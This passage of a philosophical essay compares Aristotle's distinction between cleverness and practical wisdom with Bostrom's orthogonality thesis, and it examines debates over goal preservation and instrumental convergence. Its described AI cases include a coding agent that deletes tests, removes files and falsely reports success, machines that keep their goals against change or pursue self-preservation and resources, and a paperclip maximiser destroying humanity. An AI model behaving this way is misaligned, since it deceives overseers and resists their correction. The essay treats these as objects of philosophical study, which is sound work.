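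*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* offers another reply. It argues that a person can have a "subjective" reason for an end, which consists only in preferring to pursue it, and that this is enough to generate a demand to take the means. *Against All Reason* is more sceptical and suggests that reason contains no instrumental norm at all. Such a norm would have to be one that we could reasonably expect people to follow and that they could also violate, and the paper finds that no version meets both conditions. It derives requirements to take means from people's desires instead. On that view, Korsgaard can't use the instrumental principle to prove that there are other principles, because the instrumental principle doesn't exist either.

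### Foot and Quinn on the authority of reason

Philippa Foot, an English philosopher who helped revive interest in the virtues, says in "Virtues and Vices" (1978) that clever people can take the right steps to any end, whereas wisdom concerns only good ends that belong to human life in general, such as friendship and bringing up children. A wise person knows how to achieve these ends and how much the ends are worth. Many people waste much of their lives on things that don't matter, and Foot thinks this can involve a mistaken judgement of value as well as a failure of desire.

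Unlike Aristotle, she does not think wisdom requires cleverness. She holds that any ordinary adult who really wants to can learn what a wise person knows, and that knowledge requiring special training or unusual intelligence isn't part of wisdom. The con artist would have a wise person's knowledge of means, since he knows how to comfort a lonely person, but he would not know what comfort and friendship are worth.

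But calling someone unwise is different from calling him irrational. In "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972), Foot had argued that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it is guilty of villainy but not of inconsistency. She thought that acting irrationally means defeating one's own purposes in some way, which a villain needn't do. On this view, the thief can be rational even though he lacks something important.

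Warren Quinn later persuaded her otherwise. In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), Quinn imagines a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees is off. The man has no further purpose, such as hearing music or news or avoiding silence. Quinn thinks this urge gives him no reason to turn on radios, and concludes that a desire can give someone a reason only if they see something good in what they want.

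Quinn then asks why practical reason should matter so much if its only function is to satisfy desires. When a person has worked out what she has most reason to do, she usually thinks the question of what to do is settled. But if reason only helps people get what they want, anyone whose desires are shameful will have most reason to act shamefully. Quinn can't see why practical reason should settle what we do if it takes no account of whether an action is despicable. So either practical reason doesn't have the authority we give it, or it has to take account of the worth of our ends.

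A Humean can accept that reason doesn't have this authority. He can say that the thief is fully rational but wicked, and that the wickedness is enough to object to. On this view, calling someone "rational" is no more of a compliment than calling him "efficient". We value reason because it helps us act on what we care about, which for most of us includes other people.

This reply is consistent but limited. If the thief asks, "I see that robbing her is wicked and that it will get me what I want, so what should I do?", the Humean can repeat both facts but can't say that either settles the matter. Foot went further in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She held that practical reasoning is defective if it takes no account of what makes a human will good, and so nobody can pursue a bad end with full practical rationality.

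Quinn's radio example gives less support to this conclusion than his question about authority does. Unlike the man with the radios, the thief wants money for things that really are good, a warm house and good dinners.

### Vogler's defence of rational vice

Candace Vogler bases a different view on this last point in *Reasonably Vicious*. She takes up Aquinas's remark that an action can be desirable in three ways, as useful, pleasant or fitting. She argues that means–end reasons, which she calls calculative, set the terms for any sound account of practical reason. She also takes from Aquinas the idea that wrongdoers are usually after something good. People cheat to be comfortable and betray their friends to be safe, and we can easily follow their reasoning.

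Aquinas thought that wrongdoing is contrary to reason. But Vogler argues that Aquinas could show this only because he believed that God had ordered human life towards a final end. Without this theology, Vogler argues, we have no systematic and uncontroversial way to show that wrongdoing must be contrary to reason. The philosopher Anselm Winfried Müller thinks Vogler stands out among followers of Aristotle, Aquinas and Elizabeth Anscombe for separating the moral so strictly from the rational.

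Foot's later work offers the best reply, because it tries to do without the theology. She compares human beings with other living things. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that shares the kill but never joins the hunt is defective. Human beings similarly depend on promises and trust, so a person who sees no reason to keep his word when he could profit from breaking it has a defect in his practical reasoning. Her claim is controversial, but so is almost every claim about what reason requires, including the claim that it requires only effective means. Vogler's demand for an uncontroversial argument is therefore very hard to meet.

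Still, the wolf that stays behind while the pack hunts may be well fed. Wolves in general need cooperative hunters, but that does not show that this wolf lacks anything. The thief can likewise say that he lacks nothing, even if people in general need honest advisers. Foot has shown that we can judge him as a member of a species, but he will ask why that judgement should count in *his* reasoning.

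We blame the detective's reasoning for starting from a forgery if the ink was still wet, but not if the forgery would have fooled anyone. By this standard, a man with false beliefs about what is worth having reasons badly if he has ignored good evidence. Igor, who has never met anything better than his own pleasures, may have had little evidence. But the con artist has spent his Sundays for eight months with a woman who enjoyed his company, and has seen her friend of thirty years come and go. If friendship is worth more than the money, he has had ample chance to notice. Vogler could object that the con artist has evidence only about what other people enjoy, not about what is worth having. The dispute would then be about whether there can be evidence for the worth of an end.

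### Evidence from psychopathy

Psychologists have studied people who seem both clever and bad in research on psychopathy, a cluster of traits that includes callousness, superficial charm, manipulation and impulsive antisocial behaviour. Clinicians usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which they score from an interview and a person's records. Studies using the Checklist have generally found only a weak association between psychopathy and intelligence. Robert Hare, who devised the Checklist, and Craig Neumann concluded that there is little reason to believe psychopathic people are unusually intelligent. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* recounts that Hervey Cleckley, who drew up the first formal criteria for psychopathy, had earlier described the psychopath as "usually more clever than the average person".

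Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are consistent with this. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) combined 48 independent samples and found no consistent relation between general mental ability and psychopathy or two related traits, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and total psychopathy scores, which means that differences in intelligence account for about half of one per cent of the differences in those scores. They also found that the charming and manipulative traits within psychopathy went with slightly higher intelligence and the callous ones with slightly lower.

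These results count against the popular picture of the evil genius and, at least so far as psychopathy is a measure of bad ends, against the idea that intelligent people tend to have better ones. But they can't settle whether the thief reasons badly. Aristotle noticed that a self-indulgent man can do geometry. Similarly, someone could do very well at the tasks in intelligence tests, such as completing patterns and defining words, and still judge very badly what is worth wanting.

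A more relevant question is whether psychopaths are good at pursuing their own interests. In an experiment by Joseph Newman and colleagues (1987), prisoners played a card game for money and could stop whenever they liked. The chance of winning fell steadily from nine in ten to zero. Psychopathic prisoners played longer than the others and lost more money. But the difference disappeared when the experimenters made everyone wait five seconds after each card and showed them a running record of their results.

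Heidi Maibom (2005) uses findings like this to argue that psychopaths have impaired practical reason, because they attend too narrowly to what they want at the moment and so fail to take the means to their own longer-term ends. If she is right, psychopaths are poor examples of people with intact reason and bad ends, and a Kantian can connect their immorality with a more general failure to govern themselves. Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti (2016) reply that the experiments don't show this. A player who hasn't noticed that the odds have changed has failed to learn something, which is different from refusing to take means he knows are necessary. The effect of the five-second pause suggests that he can learn it when he has time to look.

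The reply seems right about what irrationality would be in Wallace's sense, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use psychopaths as examples of Aristotelian cleverness, because a player who keeps missing changes in the odds, for whatever reason, will often fail to hit his target.

Philosophers also tend to assume that psychopaths reason normally but feel nothing, which would make them a good test of whether bad ends come from desire alone. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* casts doubt on the claim that they feel nothing. It pooled 42 effect sizes for total psychopathy scores, mostly from studies of male offenders, and found a correlation with emotional responsiveness of −0.01 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.09). The studies varied a good deal and showed some signs of publication bias, and a total score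 may again hide opposite effects. But a high score on a psychopathy scale is not a reliable sign that a person feels little.

A single brilliant and heartless swindler would show that high intelligence can go with bad ends, so averages matter less if that is the only question. It is harder to learn from offenders whether he must also judge his own interests badly, because the police have caught them. A man with the same traits who robbed his clients for thirty years and retired with a good reputation would be a much better example of the thieving adviser, but he is unlikely to appear in a prison sample.

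## How the orthogonality thesis compares with Aristotle's distinction

Even the most successful swindler has recognisably human goals, but the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) covers machines as well as people and includes goals that no human has ever had.

### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

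An artificial intelligence's only aim might therefore be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi, or to make as many paperclips as it can. In the paperclip example, which is the best known, a machine with enough ability might turn the whole Earth, including its people, into paperclips. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple aim like this than one with human values.

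He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A system may also need some intelligence to connect a goal to its decisions, and without that connection we could hardly say it had the goal. And a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long.

In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong says that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot, and goals so complicated that the agent could not function, such as one that takes five years to check. He then defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He argues that anyone who denies this must believe that there is some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could have, and therefore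 that even a whole society determined to build such an algorithm, with a million years and vast resources, would have to fail. Armstrong considers this an extraordinarily strong claim.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system a particular goal, including one that respects human beings. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky also describes the thesis as a claim about the space of possible designs, and he distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. According to the weak form, if a goal is feasible, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated.

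Yudkowsky explains the strong form by supposing that aliens offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to eat. According to the strong form, a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as we would for the money.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios like the paperclip one "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Classical decision theory makes the same assumption, since it represents what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables. This objection may be a good reason not to expect a paperclip machine. But the orthogonality thesis claims only that intelligence and values can be separated, so the objection counts against it only if separation is impossible, not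 just unusual. For the same reason, the thesis alone doesn't show that a paperclip machine is likely.

### Why the thesis does not depend on Hume

One objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn what is good and then want it. If Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone without a desire, the machine could learn any number of truths about goodness and still want only paperclips. But many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom gives three ways his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Beliefs about what is good might be able to move an agent, but a strong enough standing desire could overpower them. High intelligence might not bring those beliefs with it. Or it might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and to make it pursue any goal its builder liked.

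Aristotle would recognise some of these agents. An agent whose desire overpowers its belief about what is good resembles the incontinent adviser who borrows from the widow's account. An agent that never acquires such a belief resembles Igor, Solis's contented pleasure-seeker. But Aristotle has no counterpart to the alien system, because he thinks action needs both reasoning and desire.

Bostrom's argument relies most on the possibility that a machine could be intelligent without having the relevant beliefs, which his definition of intelligence makes easy to defend. A machine that was good at prediction would presumably learn what people call good and why. But as Yudkowsky points out, it could predict very accurately what people will say about goodness without being moved by any of it. The con artist who visited the widow on Sundays could predict her friend's behaviour in much the same way.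 Bostrom could accept the objection that such a machine doesn't truly understand goodness, since this wouldn't make it any worse at planning.

Bostrom uses an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to separate being intelligent from being reasonable. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains normally, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But on Monday he would choose agony the next day over the slightest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, and Bostrom takes no side. The man could be excellent at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays, and Bostrom would count that skill as intelligence.

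Bostrom treats moral facts in the same way. Even if anyone who fully understood them would have to act on them, an agent could be very good at means-ends reasoning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them.

One might object that Bostrom settles the question by defining intelligence as skill at means, just as Aristotle does by reserving the word "wisdom" for good people. Bostrom defends his definition by saying that this skill is what matters most for predicting what a system will do. Yudkowsky adds that a machine able to build a shell of solar collectors around a star would be just as powerful if we refused to call it intelligent.

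Armstrong would prefer the word "efficiency" because "intelligence" has too many connotations. He observes that it sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would accomplish the same task. He quotes someone who asked online how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. This example is rather too easy, since chess requires no knowledge of hunger, whereas a machine that could run a relief agency would need a great deal of knowledge about hungry people. But that knowledge doesn't guarantee the aim of feeding them, since a profiteer who buys up grain before a famine needs it too.

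### What the two accounts share

Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is close to Aristotle's cleverness. Ober and Tasioulas (2024) equate the two in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, saying that "cleverness" was Aristotle's name for the kind of intelligence a paperclip machine would have. They compare it with the strategic calculation that the Sophists taught, which aimed to get whatever the student wanted by the most efficient means.

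Aristotle's cleverness and Bostrom's intelligence don't match exactly. Cleverness includes carrying out the means, down to choosing the right moment and tone of voice, while Bostrom's definition mentions only prediction, planning and reasoning. Armstrong's definition is closer to Aristotle's because it defines an artificial intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in varied situations.

Aristotle and Bostrom both think that skill at means is neutral, and neither thinks that more of it would supply a good end. If the thieving adviser became cleverer, Aristotle would expect him to steal more. So Aristotle's claim that nobody is wise without being good is consistent with Bostrom's claim that an extremely intelligent agent might have a terrible goal. The claims would conflict only if Bostrom meant wisdom by "intelligence", or if Aristotle thought that enough cleverness turned into wisdom.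 Armstrong argues against the assumption that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and all would be well. That assumption is closer to Socrates' view of knowledge than to anything in Aristotle.

| | Aristotle | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| The ability | Cleverness: doing what leads to a target, and hitting it | Intelligence: prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning |
| Ends it can serve | Good or bad | More or less any |
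| Can an end be true or false? | Yes | He takes no side |
| Who has it | Human beings, with human desires and an upbringing | Any possible agent |
| What bad ends do to judgement | They distort judgement about what is best, but not about geometry | They need not affect skill at means |
| Kind of claim | How people are | What could exist |

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, uses Bostrom's thesis to argue that AI systems need wisdom as well as intelligence, and that this wisdom "must be installed, not deduced". In one example, a coding agent told to clean up a software project's files deletes the tests, rewrites the documentation, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Chang proposes adding a layer that would check, before a system acts, how far ahead the system has considered the consequences, whom it has taken into account, and which losses would be irreversible.

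Aristotle would agree that greater skill wouldn't have saved the tests. But Chang's layer is more like the auditors who keep the frightened adviser honest than like practical wisdom. Chang allows for this and explicitly doesn't claim that the system would have cultivated virtue. The appeal to Bostrom is less convincing. His thesis won't persuade someone who thinks that real intelligence includes questioning one's goals, because he uses "intelligence" in a narrower sense.

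### Where the comparison breaks down

The thieving adviser starts from the premise that it is best for the widow's money to become his, which Aristotle thinks is false. Yudkowsky's paperclip machine has no premise about what is best. It works out how many paperclips each action would produce and which would produce the most, and these are questions of fact. It never considers whether paperclips are worth having. Yudkowsky says the machine isn't disagreeing with him about the value of human life when it takes someone apart for material.

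If so, Aristotle's explanation of bad ends doesn't apply to the machine. Wickedness has deceived the thief about what is best, but the machine has no opinion about what is best. We could try to show the thief that friendship is worth more than money, whereas the machine would use anything we told it only to predict what we would do. This leaves open whether a machine that did have opinions about value would revise its goals.

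The thief also has other human desires, and some of them may conflict with his stealing, as Connor's wish for moderation conflicts with his indulgence. A machine with a single goal would have no conflicting wish for a reformer to encourage, so its makers would have to change the goal itself.

Armstrong argues from the range of human goals to the possibility of stranger ones. Humans already include saints, serial killers and people who enjoyed watching executions, and many people would do almost anything at gunpoint. He suggests combining the threatened person and the gunman in one algorithm, so that something people would do only under threat becomes the goal of the whole system. This is a reasonable argument about machines, but the threatened person still wants above all to stay alive, and obeys for that reason. The example therefore shows that people can direct their skills at almost anything,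 not that they could want almost anything for its own sake.

Aristotle claims that bad ends damage judgement, but he means judgement about which ends are worth having. A bad man can still work out how to get what he wants, so the claim need not conflict with Bostrom's thesis. The strong form of the thesis would be in doubt only if bad ends also made an agent worse at finding means. Yudkowsky accepts that the strong form would be false if a paperclip machine needed some defect to stop it noticing how pointless paperclips are, and if that defect limited its intelligence.

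Some intellectualist readers of Aristotle come close to saying this about people, though the observant con artist is hard for them to explain. Aristotle also blames pleasure and pain for the damage, so his account gives us no reason to expect the same damage in a machine that feels neither.

Aristotle's account is about human beings. In Book VI, chapter 7, he says that what is white or straight is always the same, but what is healthy or good differs for men and for fishes, and so practical wisdom differs too. He reports that people even credit practical wisdom to some animals that seem to show foresight about their own lives. We can't infer from facts about how people go bad that no possible machine could have a certain goal, or from the possibility of a paperclip machine that a human thief is not deceived. And if practical wisdom concerns the good of one's own kind, we would have to know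 what is good for a machine before we could call it wise, and a paperclip machine may have no good of its own.

Bostrom's graph also relies on separating what an agent finally wants from its skill at getting it. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* denies that we can do this for rational people. It argues that they take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, and judge their actions by the standards of the practice instead of directing them at a final goal. Good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics, and calling one piece the means and another the end would be artificial. Similarly, someone who cares about kindness tries to promote it kindly.

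This is close to Aristotle's view that acting well is itself the end of action, and to Wiggins's point that a step towards an end can be part of that end. If the essay is right, it isn't clear where a wise person belongs on Bostrom's graph. But the essay allows that agents who maximise some outcome may also be a natural type of agent, and the orthogonality thesis requires only that such agents be possible.

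### Machines whose makers set the target

For Aristotle, a clever person is good at reaching a target he has set himself, whereas people set the targets of machines. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) therefore starts from Aristotle's account of artefacts instead of his ethics. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, but a bed is for sleeping on only because someone made it for that. Fourie treats advanced AI systems as complicated artefacts with ends imposed by their designers, trainers and users.

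He uses this to explain instrumental goals, which are goals that serve some further goal. The second thesis in Bostrom's paper is that intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same instrumental ones, such as staying in existence, because these are useful for almost any final goal. Fourie connects this with what Aristotle calls hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams. Likewise, if a system has to plan far ahead where resources are limited, it may need to acquire resources even though nobody told it to.

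Other behaviour of this kind may be accidental, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt. Fourie concludes that developers should expect instrumental goals and manage them, because they can't remove these goals as they would a bug. Developers could, for example, have a system plan less far ahead.

The comparison with bricks is a little too strong. A house needs materials, but Bostrom says only that the shared instrumental goals would make success more likely. If an instrumental goal is useful but not necessary, developers might be able to remove it and accept a system that performs less well, so it may be possible to eliminate more of these goals than Fourie allows.

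Saying that developers impose ends on a system is also misleading if it suggests that the system has the ends they intended. Fourie himself mentions research on trained systems that stay competent while pursuing a different goal from the one they were rewarded for in training. In this respect, training is less like carpentry than like raising a child, who may also come to want something his parents never meant to teach him.

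### Whether wisdom can stay with the user

Ober and Tasioulas think that human morality depends on human nature. People are rational and social animals who communicate through language, and they can live well only by using these capacities together. A being with a different nature would have an objectively different morality, as with the Olympian gods, who often behave grotesquely by human standards. So Ober and Tasioulas doubt that human morality would properly apply to a machine, however capable, or that the machine would be sensitive to it. They recommend building AI systems as "intelligent tools", which people use after deciding which ends are worth pursuing and which means are acceptable. The users would then supply the practical wisdom, and the machine would need only something like cleverness.

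They don't rule out future systems that understand and reason about action as well as people do. But they think we should not try to build such systems, and that it would be wrong to use them as tools if we built them. They offer Aristotle's defence of slavery as a warning. Aristotle remarked that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Since shuttles couldn't, he persuaded himself that some people were by nature living tools, able to carry out complicated plans but not to deliberate about them.

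Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, go further and argue that an AI system cannot have practical wisdom, because exercising such wisdom does not consist in following rules or applying generalisations. McDowell's argument that nobody can write down what a kind person knows gives some support to this description of wisdom. It is harder to show that no machine could have wisdom of this kind, because engineers don't write out the rules that a trained system follows. The system learns from examples, and people also learn to judge new cases from earlier ones.

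The tool view assumes that people can settle the ends and the acceptable means before the machine starts work. This is reasonable for a program that looks for tumours in scans, but much less reasonable for today's agents, which carry out long tasks and choose many of the steps on their own. When a user told Chang's coding agent to clean up the repository, the agent decided what counted as clean.

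Suppose the widow's daughter asks an AI agent to keep her mother's money safe. The agent will have to choose between the annuity and keeping the house, or at least decide how to present the two plans. It can't do this well without some view of what security means for the widow. If the daughter hasn't thought about that, she has made no decision for the agent to carry out. She could tell it to ask her about every such choice, but then she would be doing much of the work she had hoped to hand over.

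Wallach and Vallor (2020), in *Moral machines*, had already argued that people can be sure of the safety of human-level and superintelligent systems only if those systems themselves embody something like virtue or moral character. They consider this a better long-term aim for AI safety research than "value alignment", which they criticise for relying on terms such as "utility function", "system goal" and "agent preference". These terms are convenient for computing but have no ethical significance of their own. A utility function, for example, assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much an agent wants them, so we could write one for the thieving adviser as easily as for the loyal one.

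On the simplest Humean reading, wisdom is just cleverness plus good ends, so a highly intelligent machine with the right final goal would already be wise. Wallach and Vallor's criticism fits better with readings on which a wise person also knows what the goal requires in a particular case. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with either view. Yudkowsky says that possible designs include nice machines as well as paperclip makers.

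Ober and Tasioulas would reply that a machine can only simulate virtue. They quote Nigel Shadbolt and Roger Hampson, who say that a soldier who defuses a bomb has courage but a robot doing the same job does not, because it feels no pain and has no fear of death. Courage is the example that supports this reply best, since it has so much to do with fear, and it is less obvious that a machine would have to feel pain to be honest.

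The AI company Anthropic has adopted an aim of this sort for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", and explains good values as genuine care and ethical motivation, with the practical wisdom to apply them skilfully. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the document Aristotelian "to its core" and identifies its aim with *phronesis*. The document's explanation of good values is closest to the Humean reading, because care supplies the end and wisdom applies it. But Anthropic also wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any useful rules itself, and to act well where those rules would fail, which is closer to McDowell's view.

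*Aligning to Virtues* supports training AI systems to have virtues, though not necessarily the ones we want in human leaders. It acknowledges a drawback: virtues leave a system more leeway in its decisions, so developers have more trouble telling whether the training has worked. For example, if an agent must never sell a widow's house without her daughter's signature, an auditor can check for the signature. But if developers have instead trained the agent to be kind to the widow, the auditor has to judge whether moving her was kind.

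## Whether a more intelligent AI would correct its own goals

If a sufficiently intelligent AI system would notice that its goals were bad and change them, developers would have less need to give it good values. People sometimes do this. A man may work for years to become rich, ask himself what the money is for, and retrain as a teacher. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who expect a superintelligent machine to go on making paperclips haven't explained why it couldn't do the same.

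### Two senses of "intelligence"

The usual argument that AI could destroy humanity, as Müller and Cannon reconstruct it, is short:

1. There is a real chance that people will build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which can include human extinction.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. Premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, where it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal one has. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, premise 2 would hold for only that part of the machine's intelligence,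 so the conclusion still wouldn't follow.

Suppose we use the instrumental meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Programs that play chess and Go already beat every human and threaten nobody, because their calculations cover only the game. In frightening stories about AI, a chess program works out that it needs electricity and that people might switch it off. It can only do so by widening its "frame", its view of what is relevant to the problem. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame enough to consider power stations would not also consider whether winning at chess matters.

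The example of the general is too weak to support the argument. She gives up the battle to win the war, but never asks whether the war is worth winning. So a mind can be very flexible about what to do next while its final goal stays fixed.

Müller and Cannon's other example is a vastly improved Go-playing program. They think the usual view draws an arbitrary line between what the program could and could not work out. On that view, it could work out that it would win if it robbed a bank and bribed its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it could not conclude that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that stabbing its opponent would hurt her, or that some things are more important than Go.

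If we use the general meaning throughout instead, premise 2 becomes doubtful, because general intelligence seems to include thinking about one's goals. They consider four things a defender of premise 2 could say about a generally intelligent machine:

- It could not reflect on its goals.
- It could reflect on them but would not.
- It would reflect on them but never revise them.
- It would revise them but not act on the revision.

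They reply that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This is true, but it shows only that some general intelligences do so, and Bostrom's thesis requires only that others could exist that don't.

### Judging a new goal by the present one

The mathematician Olle Häggström goes through the four options in his reply (Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*). He rejects the first because a machine that surpasses people at every kind of thinking must be able to think about goals. He rejects the fourth because by a machine's goal he means whatever it acts to achieve, so a machine that announced a new goal and carried on as before would not have changed its goal. He leaves the second open, since how often a machine reflects on its final goal may depend on its design. He mostly defends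 the third, in these steps:

1. A machine that wants only to make paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal.
2. To answer, it needs a standard for what makes one goal better than another.
3. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
4. If it switched goals, it would normally make fewer paperclips.
5. So it keeps the goal it has.

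This is the usual argument for *goal preservation*, the claim that agents with almost any final goal will try to keep it. There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that can read the paperclip maker's code and threatens to destroy it unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the stronger machine will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker rewrites its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips, not because it has had any moral insight. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases of this kind to argue that some pairings of intelligence and goal can last in some environments but not in others.

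Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that abandoning a goal isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has, because by the time the goal goes unachieved, the agent no longer has it. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic says that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall blue and knows she must keep the goal to finish painting it.

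Who is right depends on what instrumental rationality requires. If instrumental rationality is the rule about combinations of attitudes that Wallace takes from Broome, Marian can satisfy it either by taking the means or by giving up her aim. But Southan says in the discussion that the argument isn't a prediction about what an agent would do. If Marian's desire for a blue wall controls her actions, she will press the button whether or not reason requires it.

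Another participant in the discussion puts the matter in symbols. Let *V*₀(*s*) be the value of a state of the world *s* by the agent's present standard, and *V*ₜ(*s*) its value by whatever standard the agent will have at time *t*. Häggström's machine tries to make this sum as large as it can:

*V*₀(*s*₁) + *V*₀(*s*₂) + *V*₀(*s*₃) + …

A different machine might maximise *V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + *V*₃(*s*₃) + …, evaluating each state by the goal it has at the time. It would change its goal to one that is very easy to satisfy, such as keeping things as they already are. So not protecting its goals doesn't make a machine more likely to acquire good ones.

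### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon conflate two senses of an "accessible" thought in their question about the Go machine. A thought is accessible in the weak sense if the machine can consider whether it is true, and in the strong sense if the machine can also conclude that it is. A superintelligent machine could consider any thought we can, but some thoughts, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, become less accessible in the strong sense as intelligence increases, because they are false.

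Häggström then asks what it would mean for the machine to think that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, and a clever machine won't accept it. If it means more suffering than pleasure in the world, the machine can accept the thought and carry on, because it doesn't care about suffering. He admits that this leaves out a third possibility, that the words refer to an objective badness that would matter to any intelligent agent.

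In an online debate about their paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, Müller and Cannon said that, on their interpretation of the orthogonality thesis, an agent cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. Another participant replied that agents can consider anything without being moved by it. This reading of Bostrom is better, since he makes no claim about which thoughts an agent can have. To refute him, Müller and Cannon would need the further premise that anyone who thinks well enough about a bad goal will give it up.

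*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a different assumption, that superintelligent machines would have only a primitive understanding of morality. In the paper, a language model is asked to imagine that its sole aim is to cure cancer quickly, and is then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answers that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks disaster would come from a machine misunderstanding its instructions. But the answer doesn't show that the model would act on this understanding, since the con artist would also tell the widow, if she asked, that he would never take her money.

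Häggström suggests that people drift between goals because they don't know clearly what they want, and that a machine's fixed goal would be a sign of resolution. He thinks the nearest human example is a drug addict who robs his mother for his next dose. This is an odd example of resolution, because many addicts wish they could stop, and Aristotle would call those addicts incontinent.

Müller and Cannon's more useful point is that we often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. The man who gave up making money to teach may have wanted to be useful all along. If so, he judged the goal of making money by standards he already had, as Häggström's machine does, but he had more standards than the machine. The disagreement about the third option therefore depends partly on whether a machine would have a single final goal, like the paperclip maker, or several that could conflict.

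The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maker couldn't use a more fundamental measure of value, see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, and switch goals. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had making paperclips as its final goal. Its final goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. Someone who thinks that intelligence leads to moral knowledge, and moral knowledge to action, will deny that assumption.

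### What moral realism would have to add

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. *Against Coercion* (2026) concludes that if they are right, and if AI systems are rational agents, such systems could discover objective values and adopt them voluntarily. They would then depart from our values only where ours are mistaken. But realism alone doesn't lead to this conclusion. Häggström says it also takes a claim about knowledge and a claim about motivation, and he calls the whole package the "Moral Realism Tall Order". We can divide it a little more finely:

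1. There are objective moral truths, and they apply to machines as well as to people.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent will come to know them.
3. Any agent that knows them is motivated to act on them.
4. This motivation is stronger than any goal the agent already has.

If all four are true, the paperclip maker will stop making paperclips for their own sake. Whether it spares us depends on what the moral truths are. Häggström points to a passage where Bostrom supposes that pleasure is the only good. A perfectly moral machine might then turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way.

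Premise 2 is harder to establish than it looks. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that realists disagree radically about which moral claims are true, and that realism provides no method for deriving correct values from data about human behaviour. A superintelligent machine might be better than we are at settling such disputes, but only if there is evidence it can use, and philosophers don't agree on what would count as evidence for a moral truth.

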